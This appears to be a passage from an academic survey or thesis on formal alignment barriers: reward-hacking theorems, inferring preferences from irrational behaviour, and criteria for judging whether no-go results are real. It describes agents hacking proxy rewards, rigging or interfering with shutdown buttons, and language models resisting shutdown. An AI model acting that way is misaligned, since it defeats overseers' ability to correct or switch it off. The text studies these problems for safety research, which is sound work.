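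Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving an agent's proxy reward could make its behaviour worse. A *policy* specifies how an agent acts in each situation, possibly at random. Write *J*₁(π) for the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less, and *J*₂(π) for its total proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

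> *J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a policy that scores higher on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward. Two rewards are always unhackable if one is *trivial*, giving every policy the same value, or if they are *equivalent*, ranking all policies in the same order. The interesting question is whether a simpler proxy can be unhackable when neither condition holds.

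A proxy reward can sometimes leave out part of what the owner values and still be unhackable. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen never reverses a preference. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any detail that remains.

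### Fixed choices and mixtures

The robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The result changes if an agent can choose at random. Suppose it has three actions:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The two rewards rank the actions in the same order, so they are unhackable for an agent that always makes a fixed choice. An agent that takes the first action 55% of the time and the third 45% of the time gets an average true reward of 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 and an average proxy reward of 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. The second action scores 1 on both, so the mixture is better than the second action according to the proxy but worse according to the true reward. This makes the pair hackable. The same happens whenever the agent takes the third action between a third and half of the time and the first action otherwise.

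Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights, called *visit counts*, measure how often the policy takes each action in each situation. In the example, the possible mixtures form a triangle with one action at each corner. Mixtures with equal true reward lie along parallel lines, and so do mixtures with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, they cross, and near a crossing there is always a direction that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

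The argument uses only a small patch of the triangle, so the theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set* (roughly, a policy together with all slight variations on it). Restricting the agent to almost optimal or almost deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the agent takes the second action 99% of the time, the first 0.55% and the third 0.45%. Its true reward is 0.999 and its proxy reward is 1.0035, so the proxy still wrongly ranks this policy above always taking the second action.

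For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually change the true reward into its opposite. Two policies that had different values must tie just before their order reverses, and the reward at that point is the proxy. With the three fixed actions, for example, (0, 1, 1) is such a proxy because it makes the second and third actions tie without reversing the order of any two actions.

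Skalse and colleagues required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. For example, if the set has only two policies and the true reward prefers one of them, a non-trivial proxy must either agree, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or disagree, which makes the two rewards hackable. The correction is minor, since most sets with three or more policies meet the extra condition.

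The positive theorem establishes only that some unhackable proxy exists, so the designer's proxy may still be hackable. A finite set of policies can also be too large for anyone to compare one by one. For example, an agent with two actions in each of 100 situations has 2^100 deterministic policies.

### The policies that training reaches

Many learning agents choose at random, as language models usually do when they pick the next word, so the negative theorem covers a more realistic set of policies than the positive one. But training passes through only a few of these policies. In the example, an agent that always takes the second action can raise its proxy reward fastest by taking the third more often, which also raises its true reward. If it continues until the proxy reward is as high as possible, it always takes the third action, which also has the highest true reward. Maximizing this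 proxy therefore does no harm, even though the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and saying that a hackable pair is far from certain to be hacked. For example, a dishwashing reward can count as hackable because it gives less reward for solving climate change than for washing dishes, although no robot is likely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite evidence that the danger is real. Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five.

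The definition doesn't separate these five from the other four, because it doesn't account for how much a wrong ranking reduces true reward. Even a proxy of (0, 1, 2.000001) is hackable in the example. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only mistakes that reduce true reward by more than some amount. With the proxy (0, 1, 3), a wrong ranking always reduces it by less than a third of a point, which a designer might accept.

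Another option is to compare only the policies that matter for a particular decision. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers two, a reference policy and the policy that maximizes the repaired reward, and proves that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable relative to this pair. So if the maximizing policy scores higher than the reference on the repaired reward, it is at least as good on the true one. The result does not cover other policies that training might produce, but it can help someone decide whether to replace the reference policy.

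*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how much it helps to tolerate small mistakes in a related problem, where the reward is right but the agent's model of the world is slightly wrong. Under a strict definition, if the agent may use any policy, the result is again negative. Any two models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless the models are equivalent or one is trivial.

A relaxed definition counts a disagreement only if each model rates its own top choice above the other's by more than a chosen margin. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's probability for any event after a single action is off by at most 0.001. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, it can earn at most 10 in total, and a margin of about 0.09 rules out every disagreement. With a factor of 0.99, it can earn at most 100, but the margin has to be about 9.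 A tenfold longer horizon therefore allows mistakes about a hundred times as large, so a more patient agent makes the problem worse, as in the shutdown theorems.

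## Inferring what an irrational agent wants from its behaviour

The theorems about reward hacking compare a proxy with the true reward, but they don't explain how a designer could find out the true reward. An AI could infer what people want by watching what they do, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The robot gardener in the off-switch game did something similar with its owner's decisions. But people make mistakes, so the AI also has to work out which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that no amount of observation can settle this, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

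### One set of choices, several sets of wishes

Their model has two hidden parts. A *reward* *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants. A *planner* *p* turns a reward into behaviour, and contains everything about how the person goes about getting it, including biases and bad habits. The observer sees only the resulting policy:

> π = *p*(*R*)

Suppose Nina takes crisps instead of an apple every evening, then stays up watching television instead of going to bed. At least four pairs of planner and reward predict exactly this:

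| Planner | Reward for crisps and apple | Reward for television and bed |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 |
| Takes crisps and watches television whatever the rewards are | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Takes the highest reward, but can't leave a screen at night | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

A household robot would treat Nina differently depending on which pair it believed. If she is rational, it should buy more crisps and leave the television on. If she is anti-rational, it should hide the crisps and the remote control. If she wants nothing, it doesn't matter what the robot does. Her friends would probably choose the last row, in which case the robot should buy crisps and remind her to go to bed.

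Watching Nina for another year would not help. Each new choice adds a column to the table, and we can fill it in so that every row still fits. In the model, the observer already knows what Nina would do in every possible situation, and even that is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces her policy π. The anti-rational row generalises too. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If *p*(*R*) = π, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so a person who wants −*R* but pursues its opposite behaves exactly like one who wants *R* and pursues it.

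This ignorance can lead to large losses. Suppose the robot has to bring Nina either crisps or an apple, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. Whichever it brings, the other could have been worth 2 more. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no other method guarantees less. The general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, is that for any policy, some possible reward makes the robot's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

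The problem gets worse if the AI can influence the person it is watching. If a manipulative advert gets Nina to buy a blender, her purchase fits both the theory that she wanted one and the theory that the advert overrode her wishes. An advertising system that assumes she is rational will conclude that she likes blenders.

### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Two of the rows look contrived, and scientists normally deal with contrived theories by preferring simpler ones that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They then show how to build the contrived pairs cheaply:

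1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit Nina's behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The program now produces her policy.
3. Add an instruction to make a planner that always follows this policy, and set the reward to zero.

If the extra instructions have length *c*, then:

> *K*(contrived pair) ≤ *K*(simplest pair) + *c*

If describing the simplest pair takes a million bits and the instructions take 100, describing the contrived pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. A similar construction assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Nina does and 0 to everything else, and uses a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs to the description.

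Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. If we count running time as well as length, the explanation that Nina acts purely from habit still counts as simple, because its planner doesn't use the reward and so runs as fast as the policy itself. We might instead require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the pairs we have just built, but we could still describe Nina as acting from habit in half of all situations and maximizing her reward perfectly in the other half.

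### What the constant leaves open

The inequality shows only that the contrived pairs are *nearly* as simple as the simplest one. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve a theory's prior probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 100 bits makes the simpler theory about 10^30 times as likely as the other. If the shortest way to describe Nina's behaviour is to describe her actual wishes and failings, a preference for simplicity could still pick them out decisively, despite the inequality.

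A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that published the work, raised a related complaint about the submitted draft. The draft's formal argument assumed that a description of someone's biases adds more than five times the constant to a description of their behaviour. This assumption is stronger when the constant is larger, so the reviewer asked for an upper limit on the constant. The published version gives none. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if its constant is "intuitively low enough", and they conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the contrived ones.

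The evidence offered for the conjecture is that a full account of human bias would have to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended planner has to get the size of every such effect right. This shows that the planner is complicated, but Nina's behaviour is complicated too, and the planner may still be the shortest way to produce it.

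Their evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational is more persuasive. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two observers disagree about which parts of the same behaviour reflect wishes and which are mistakes, a rule based only on behaviour and simplicity can match at most one of their views.

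The complaint about constants also fails against the reversed pair, because changing a single word turns a planner that looks for the highest reward into one that looks for the lowest, without necessarily making it longer. Physicists could similarly reverse the sign of every electric charge and have an equally simple theory, but they would lose nothing, because both theories predict the same experimental results. The two theories of Nina also make the same predictions, but the robot uses them to decide what to do for her, so with the wrong sign it would work against what she wants.

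### Looking inside, and looking at other people

The theorem assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has a full house and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls. She may want to win money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, in which case she estimates her chance from his confidence and calls if it is below a half. Her call fits both explanations, although the calculations behind it are different.

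Anyone who could read Alice's program would know which she wanted, if the variable named "chance of winning" really represented that. Brains don't have named variables, so a neuroscientist would first have to work out what each part represents. Still, Alice's internal workings provide evidence that no record of her behaviour in that hand contains.

People judge what others want and when they are being irrational without looking inside their brains, and these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would need some too. They compare this need to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive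 what ought to be from what is, and they hope that an AI given a few simple assumptions could learn the rest from data.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for teaching an AI to tell preferences from biases using a few labelled examples. In the optimistic scenario, the designers show the AI cases such as an irrelevant number swaying someone's judgment, and label them as biases. The AI can then make sense of psychology papers and novels, which contain far more information about people's wishes than the labels do. Without the labels, a psychology paper is just more behaviour to the AI, showing only that somebody wrote it. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks that being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very close to having a taste for something,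 and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. The AI would then keep making mistakes whenever it moved beyond its examples. Copying people's ability to understand each other might not help either, because that ability could be just as entangled with the rest of the brain.

In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Nina might never switch the television off at eleven but be glad if the robot did. The difference suggests that a bias affects either her actions or her approval. The robot still has to assume that her approval is the better guide to what she wants, but it may need fewer such assumptions than if it had only her actions.

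### Which rewards behaviour can identify

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. A popular choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes good actions likelier than bad ones without ruling out mistakes:

> Pr(*a*) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the total value of taking action *a* and then continuing well, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1, crisps are worth 2 and an apple is worth 1, Nina takes crisps about 73% of the time. The model rules out the anti-rational explanation, so the observer can now infer that she prefers crisps.

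Some ambiguity remains even if this model is exactly right. Nina would also take crisps 73% of the time if the values were 5 and 4, because only the difference affects her choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes all the rewards that lead to the same behaviour for a closely related model, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity is a fact about the model and not a fault of any particular method. For any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, the observer can't distinguish a reward *r* from:

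> *r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*)

where *s*′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 5 when Nina is at work and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. Taking the bus to work then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but going home costs an extra 5 one step later, which is also worth 4.5 when she boards the bus. The two cancel, so her choices don't change.

A designer can add a rule that selects one of these rewards, but if the rule is only a convention, the reward it selects may not be Nina's. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that for the standard planners, a learned reward is good enough in the environment where the AI learned it, but may fail in a new one. If the bus company changes the route so that Nina's bus now goes to the park, the learned reward still includes 4.5 for boarding.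 But she no longer has to leave work, so the penalty that offset the 4.5 no longer applies, and the AI overrates the bus.

The discount factor and the person's beliefs are unknown too, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone doesn't determine both of these and the reward. But if we know the reward, we can sometimes work out the beliefs. For example, if a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, we can infer what they expect to happen from their choices, given some restrictions on the form of those expectations.

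### When the model of the person is wrong

Nobody has a planner that describes people exactly, so it matters how much a small error affects the result. Skalse and Abate find that the standard planners tolerate some errors, but that a slightly wrong discount factor or model of the environment can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose Nina is barely willing to give up something worth 1 today for a benefit in 100 days. If her discount factor is 0.99 per day, the benefit is worth about 2.7 to her when it arrives. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would infer that it is worth about 169.

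An AI can also infer the wrong reward if it is wrong about how rational people are. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) explains that assuming people are Boltzmann-rational reliably leads to the right policies only if they choose the best action more often than any other. Nina stays up watching television most nights, so an AI that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that she prefers television to sleep. The paper also cites a result by Hong and colleagues that, when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the planner can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured the distance between rewards in a way that doesn't track how differently those rewards make an agent behave.

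Modelling people's systematic irrationality can give better results than assuming they are perfectly rational, according to earlier research described in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, though the designer has to choose the model of memory and the observer has to know how the environment works. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) instead assumes that people weigh the cost of paying attention, and infers a set of possible utilities from their choices in several environments.

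### Adding information

Other researchers assume less than a full model of the planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and a limit on how far each falls short of the best possible performance. The method rules out any reward under which a demonstrator would fall short by more than their limit, and keeps the rest. A tight enough limit excludes the anti-rational Nina, who does as badly as possible by her own standards. It can't exclude the Nina who wants nothing, because anything she does is equally good by her standards.

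When several rewards remain, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the option with the best worst-case result across them. This is sensible if the remaining rewards are fairly similar. But if they include both *R* and −*R*, the robot must again decide about the crisps by tossing a coin.

Schwarzer and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and collect examples of behaviour for which they know the reward. They then train a system to predict the reward from the behaviour, without modelling the planner. With enough data, and under standard assumptions, its predictions become as good as the behaviour allows. The system came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark with suboptimal behaviour, and in simulated robot-arm tasks it could learn even from very poor demonstrations. If the people in the examples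 always did the opposite of what they wanted, the system could learn that pattern too.

The method works only if people behave the same way when the system is in use as they did in the examples. It also has to start with the right rewards. An experimenter who tells someone to move a robot arm to a certain spot knows that person's goal. Nobody has a comparable list of what people want from their careers or friendships, and anyone who wrote one would have to decide which of people's choices were mistakes.

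The ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem therefore looks like a real difficulty for anyone who can observe only behaviour. Replacing rewards with utilities, or program length with running time, doesn't remove it. We could drop the division into planner and reward and just predict what Nina will do, but a robot that only imitated her would also stay up late, and the goal was to help her get what she wants. Information from outside her behaviour reduces the ambiguity, and designers nearly always have some of it. Nobody has shown how much they would need for an AI that helps with more than narrow tasks, and the answer depends largely on which of Armstrong's two scenarios is closer to the truth.

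## How to tell a real difficulty from an artifact

The doubt about what Nina wants has remained in every reformulation that gives the observer only behaviour, whereas Ben's contradiction in matching pennies disappeared once he and Ann could consult an oracle. Comparing such cases suggests seven tests for telling whether a formal obstacle is a real difficulty. Each test settles at least one case and leaves another open.

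### Drop the assumptions one at a time

A proof uses its assumptions together, so changing one and keeping the rest can show whether the obstacle depends on it. For example, an agent that receives Armstrong's compensation for shutdown will rig its own shutdown button if its designers calculate the compensation with a conditional expectation. If they use a causal counterfactual and change nothing else, the rigging stops, so the conditional expectation was causing it.

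In a famous case from physics, von Neumann offered a proof that no *hidden variables*, facts about a particle that quantum mechanics leaves out, could determine the result of every measurement in advance. He assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages. This holds for quantum averages, but Bell objected in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966) that von Neumann also applied it to states in which the hidden variables fix every result. In such a state, a quantity's average is the value that a measurement would give. In suitable units, measuring a particle's spin along either of two perpendicular directions gives +1 or −1, while measuring the sum of these two quantities gives about +1.41 or −1.41. No combination of +1 and −1 adds up to either value, so the assumption rules out hidden variables almost at once.

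Bell saw no reason to accept the additivity assumption, because each of the three measurements needs a magnet pointing in a different direction. Without that assumption, he could construct hidden variables for a single spinning particle that give exactly the quantum averages. He then examined a stronger theorem, based on work by Andrew Gleason, which requires additivity only for quantities that people can measure together. It still rules out hidden variables in all but the simplest systems. Bell traced this result to the unstated assumption that a measurement gives the same result whatever else the experimenter measures at the same time.

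People can also disagree about whether a statement is an assumption at all. In *Homer nodded* (2018), Mermin and Schack side with Bell. They report that von Neumann's defenders Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks read additivity as a definition of what it means to add quantities that nobody can measure together, and a definition can't be false. Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines such sums. In *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), Dieks argues that von Neumann only meant to exclude hidden variables that fit the framework of quantum mechanics. The debate has lasted almost a hundred years, according to *Hidden Variables* (2024).

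Bell could check his model exactly because hidden variables had to reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics, but alignment theorists have no comparable standard for a corrigible agent. Thornley's shutdown theorems are also harder to sort out because they no longer apply if the agent has incomplete preferences, can learn something from its owner's decision, or dislikes interfering with the button for its own sake. Any one of these changes is enough, so the test doesn't show which assumption is responsible for the difficulty.

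### Compare the requirements with the goal

The theorem about detecting harm rules out a test that works for every possible program, but a hospital only needs to know whether the program that runs its drug pump is harmful.

Mismatches like this are easy to miss because a proof that a strong requirement can't be met can look like a proof that a weaker one can't be met either. Dardashti points out that the second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, and takes an example from Cuffaro's *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2015). Another of Bell's theorems limits what a theory with only local causes can predict about distant measurements. That limit applies to anyone who wants to replace quantum mechanics with such a theory, but not to someone who only wants an ordinary computer to reproduce the quantum statistics, because the program need not be a plausible account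 of the world.

Whether an AI needs proof before it trusts a successor depends on how many times it will redesign itself. Christiano expects tens of redesigns, while Yudkowsky's example has a billion. The test doesn't settle whether proof is needed, because work on the formalism can't show how many redesigns to expect.

### Ask for a design that works

Anyone who calls an obstacle an artifact should be able to describe an agent or procedure that meets the goal. Leike and colleagues did this for the grain of truth problem by describing strategies that consult a reflective oracle. Their result shows that a grain of truth is possible, and it doesn't depend on reinterpreting the older negative theorems.

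Reinterpreting a theorem is much easier than finding a design. *The Deterministic Horizon* attaches a design rule to each of sixteen impossibility results, but listing the rules doesn't produce a system that follows them all. The thesis considers six ways to combine results from different areas. It proves a combined result for one, reports an obstruction for another and leaves four open.

Dardashti advises treating a no-go theorem at first as an invitation to look for a way round it. This advice depends on people finding one, as physicists often have. David Bohm produced a hidden-variable theory twenty years after von Neumann's proof against such theories. Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten proved in 1980 that gravitons, the supposed carriers of gravity, can't be made of other particles, and theorists now have many counterexamples. Dardashti suggests that one could infer from this record that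 people will find ways round current no-go theorems too.

The inference is weaker in alignment. Dardashti's examples are theorems that someone found a way around, so they don't show how often the search for one fails. Physicists can also compare a new theory with observations, and *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) notes that such comparisons can rule out whole classes of explanation. Alignment theorists mostly check a new design against requirements they wrote themselves. Holtman's agents therefore don't settle the shutdown problem, since he himself found the list of requirements incomplete.

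### Change the formalism

*No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) treats no-go theorems as limits on the frameworks used to prove them. If the same obstacle appears in a framework with different rules, the first framework is probably not the cause. Exact self-trust fails in both arithmetic and probabilistic reasoning. It seems that no reasoner able to refer to itself can trust its later conclusions without exception. But the exceptions are much smaller with probabilities, where a slightly less exact version of the principle works.

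New versions of a problem help show whether a difficulty is real only if they rest on different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds when we replace rewards with utilities, or program length with running time. But each version divides a person into wishes and a way of pursuing them, and allows only behaviour as evidence. Together, these versions give little more evidence than one would, so they don't settle whether the difficulty is real.

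Patience is a more interesting candidate for a real difficulty. Greater patience makes the problem worse in Thornley's theorems, in Nayebi's, and in the work on imperfect world models. These results concern different questions, so they are less likely to share an artifact. But two of the three use the same discounted sum of rewards, so the results aren't fully independent.

Computer scientists have made the idea of independent methods exact in one case, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check (P versus NP). Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, gave all the computers an oracle, an imaginary device that answers in one step whether a string of 0s and 1s is on a fixed list. They found one oracle that makes the answer yes and another that makes it no. A proof method that works the same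 way with every oracle therefore can't answer the original question.

They built the second oracle by going through all the fast programs one by one. Suppose a program has to report whether the list contains any string of length *n*, and takes at most *n*² steps. When *n* is 10, it can ask about at most 100 of the 1,024 possible strings. If it reports that there are none, they put one of the strings it didn't ask about on the list. If it reports that there is one, they leave all the strings of that length off. Either way, the program is wrong, although anyone who was told the right string could confirm it with a single question.

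Baker and colleagues concluded that ordinary diagonalization, the kind of argument Turing used for the halting problem, was unlikely to settle P versus NP. They also noticed that their result depends on how a program uses its oracle. If the program has to read the oracle in order from a tape, their proofs no longer work.

A similar check is useful for the theorem about harm, whose proof also works for other behaviours and so can't depend on anything special about harm. But the comparison with alignment is limited, because P versus NP has an exact statement that everyone accepts, and "works whatever the oracle is" describes an exact class of methods. When several proposals for safe shutdown fail, theorists can rarely define what the proposals had in common precisely enough to prove that the next one of the same kind will fail too.

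### Look for something that already does it

People routinely work out what others want. This settles whether the task is possible, at least for everyday wishes.

People can't describe the shared assumptions they rely on well enough for anyone to program them. An example from nature shows that some mechanism works without showing what that mechanism is. People had played chess for centuries, but watching them didn't help Edgar Allan Poe see how a machine could play.

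The mechanism may also work only in the conditions where we find it. People trust their own reasoning, which suggests that Löb's theorem doesn't prevent ordinary self-trust. But no one has had to approve many rewrites of their own brain, so the example doesn't settle whether human-style trust is reliable enough for a self-modifying AI. The example also has to be a case of the behavior in question. MuZero doesn't resist being switched off, but it doesn't know it has an off switch, and Thornley's theorems are about agents that do.

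### Find the price of the escape

A way around an obstacle can be as difficult as the obstacle itself. Carey and Everitt's algorithm for safe shutdown clearly moves the difficulty elsewhere, because running it exactly requires people's true utility function.

Whether a workaround is acceptable depends on the goal, as two of Dardashti's examples show. O'Raifeartaigh rejected one way of combining symmetries as physically unreasonable because it needed extra dimensions. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that physicists couldn't simulate neutrinos on a grid of points. Other physicists got round this by giving the grid an extra dimension. They only wanted to do calculations, so it didn't matter that real space has no such dimension.

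The loss from incomplete preferences is harder to judge for the same reason. Thorstad and the designers of neutral agents agree that such an agent gives up some coins, but disagree about how useful it must be to meet the goal.

### Look for the failure in built systems

Pan and colleagues' experiments show that imperfect proxies cause problems in practice, even though Skalse and colleagues' theorem also rules out proxies that do no harm. The evidence on shutdown is much less clear, because a system can fail in the way a theorem predicts for an unrelated reason, and plainer instructions were enough to stop three leading language models from resisting.

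It is easy to read too much into the absence of a predicted failure. If a theorem is valid, a system that never fails as predicted must violate one of the theorem's conditions, and we need to find out which. No AI has refused to build a successor because of Löb's theorem, but no system in use acts only on proofs, so their record is no evidence about agents that do. MuZero is safe to switch off because it lacks information that a more capable system could acquire. The absence of a failure is more reassuring when a system has had good opportunities to fail and meets all the theorem's conditions except one that its designers can keep it from meeting later.

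### The cases compared

In the table, A means the test suggests that the difficulty is an artifact, M that it has moved, and R that it is real. A dash means the test gives no clear answer or nobody has the evidence to apply it.

| Obstacle | Assumptions | Goal | Design | Other formalisms | Existing examples | Price | Built systems | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
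| A reasoner can't trust its later conclusions | A | – | A | A, R | A | – | – | Artifact of requiring proof | High |
| An agent can't tell whether to build a successor | – | – | – | R | – | M | – | Relocated | Low |
| A compensated agent rigs its button | A | – | A | – | – | – | – | Artifact | High |
| Utility indifference doesn't make shutdown safe | – | – | – | – | – | M | – | Relocated | Medium |
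| A useful agent interferes with its button | – | – | – | R | – | – | – | Relocated | Low |
| Players can't learn to predict their equals | A | – | A | A | – | M | – | Artifact, apart from the shared oracle | High |
| No test finds harm in every program | A | A | A | R | A | – | – | Artifact | High |
| No simpler proxy ranks every policy correctly | A | A | – | – | – | – | R | Real, but overstated by the theorem | Medium |
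| Behaviour alone doesn't reveal wishes | R | – | – | – | R | R | – | Real | High |

The verdicts give some letters more weight than others. The obstacle about harm gets an R because the halting problem is undecidable under every standard definition of computation, but that R matters little if nobody needs a test that works for every program. A working design counts for more than several suggestive answers, so confidence is high for the grain of truth problem and low for the successor problem. The dashes under "built systems" are there mostly because these theorems have little in common with the systems people have been able to test.

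### Whether "artifact" has a settled meaning

Cook distinguished representation from artifact to answer Michael Tye and R. M. Sainsbury, who had argued that exact mathematics is almost useless for studying words like "tall", because its precision removes the vagueness. The London Underground map has features of both kinds. It shows the order of the stations correctly, but an inch on the map doesn't represent a fixed distance. Passengers can check this by taking a train, and a theorist of vagueness can ask people how they use "tall". Alignment theorists are often modelling agents that don't exist yet, so they have much less to check their models against.

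The word "artifact" is easy to abuse. Rosanna Keefe, in *Modelling vagueness* (2012), criticizes people who defend a theory by calling its unwelcome features mere artifacts. Someone who dislikes Thornley's theorems could dismiss complete preferences as an artifact, and someone who likes expected utility could insist that completeness represents something essential about rational agents.

A critic could go further and doubt all the verdicts in the table. Nobody has an agreed formal definition of trust, corrigibility or what a person wants, so the critic could argue that we can't tell whether a new formalism still expresses the original goal. For example, a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs approximately and in the long run. If that counts as trust, the Löbian obstacle to belief was an artifact. But someone who needs an AI to be right about a billion rewrites could object that the theorists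 have replaced the goal with an easier one.

An informal goal can become precise enough with time. In the 1930s, mathematicians had no agreed definition of a mechanical calculation. Alonzo Church, Turing and others proposed definitions that looked very different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions, so hardly anyone thinks the halting problem is an artifact of Turing's machines. Definitions in alignment have not converged in this way, but people can often still agree about particular cases. A dam program has failed if it relies on emergency pumps that never start, and so has a building-site agent whose machines keep running after someone presses the stop button. If either counted as a success under a new formalism, that formalism would plainly not capture the goal.

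The critic is right about the cases on which people disagree. Thornley wants to be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, while Thorstad has a more modest goal. An obstacle to the first goal may be no obstacle to the second, so it is better to give a separate verdict for each than to argue over the word. This is one reason for the low confidence in the table's verdict on the shutdown theorems. The grain of truth problem is easier to judge because Kalai and Lehrer wrote down the condition in 1993, long before anyone found a large set of strategies that met it.

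## What students and supervisors should conclude from a formal barrier

Students rarely have a target as clear as Kalai and Lehrer's condition. They may read about a barrier and feel sure it can't matter, or prove one themselves and wonder whether to abandon the project. Two posts on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers discuss unfinished work, show what can go wrong in each case.

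### An escape without a new agent

A newcomer to AI safety wrote *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* after finding the obstacle hard to believe, since people rely on their own reasoning every day. The post starts from the fact that a formal theory is only a set of symbols with rules for rearranging them. Before anyone can use the theory to reason about a dam or a chessboard, someone has to supply a *semantic map*, which links the symbols to things in the world. Whether the theory's conclusions are true depends on this map. For example, a chess program whose rules leave out castling can follow them perfectly and still evaluate a position wrongly. No proof inside the theory can rule out this kind of mismatch, and the argument for this doesn't rely on Löb's theorem.

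According to the newcomer, an agent that uses a theory must therefore believe, outside the theory, that its proofs lead to true conclusions. The agent can't prove this, but it can test the belief against experience and revise it. The belief applies to proofs from any source, so an agent that acts on its own proofs has the same reason to act on a successor's. It can then leave the proving to a more powerful subordinate, which removes the obstacle completely.

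A critic in the comments asked what this agent would do differently from the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft. The newcomer answered that it would reason the same way, and that designers should stop requiring it to prove its own soundness. The critic replied that an agent with a semantic map "in its back pocket" is still the same agent, so the same proofs apply to it.

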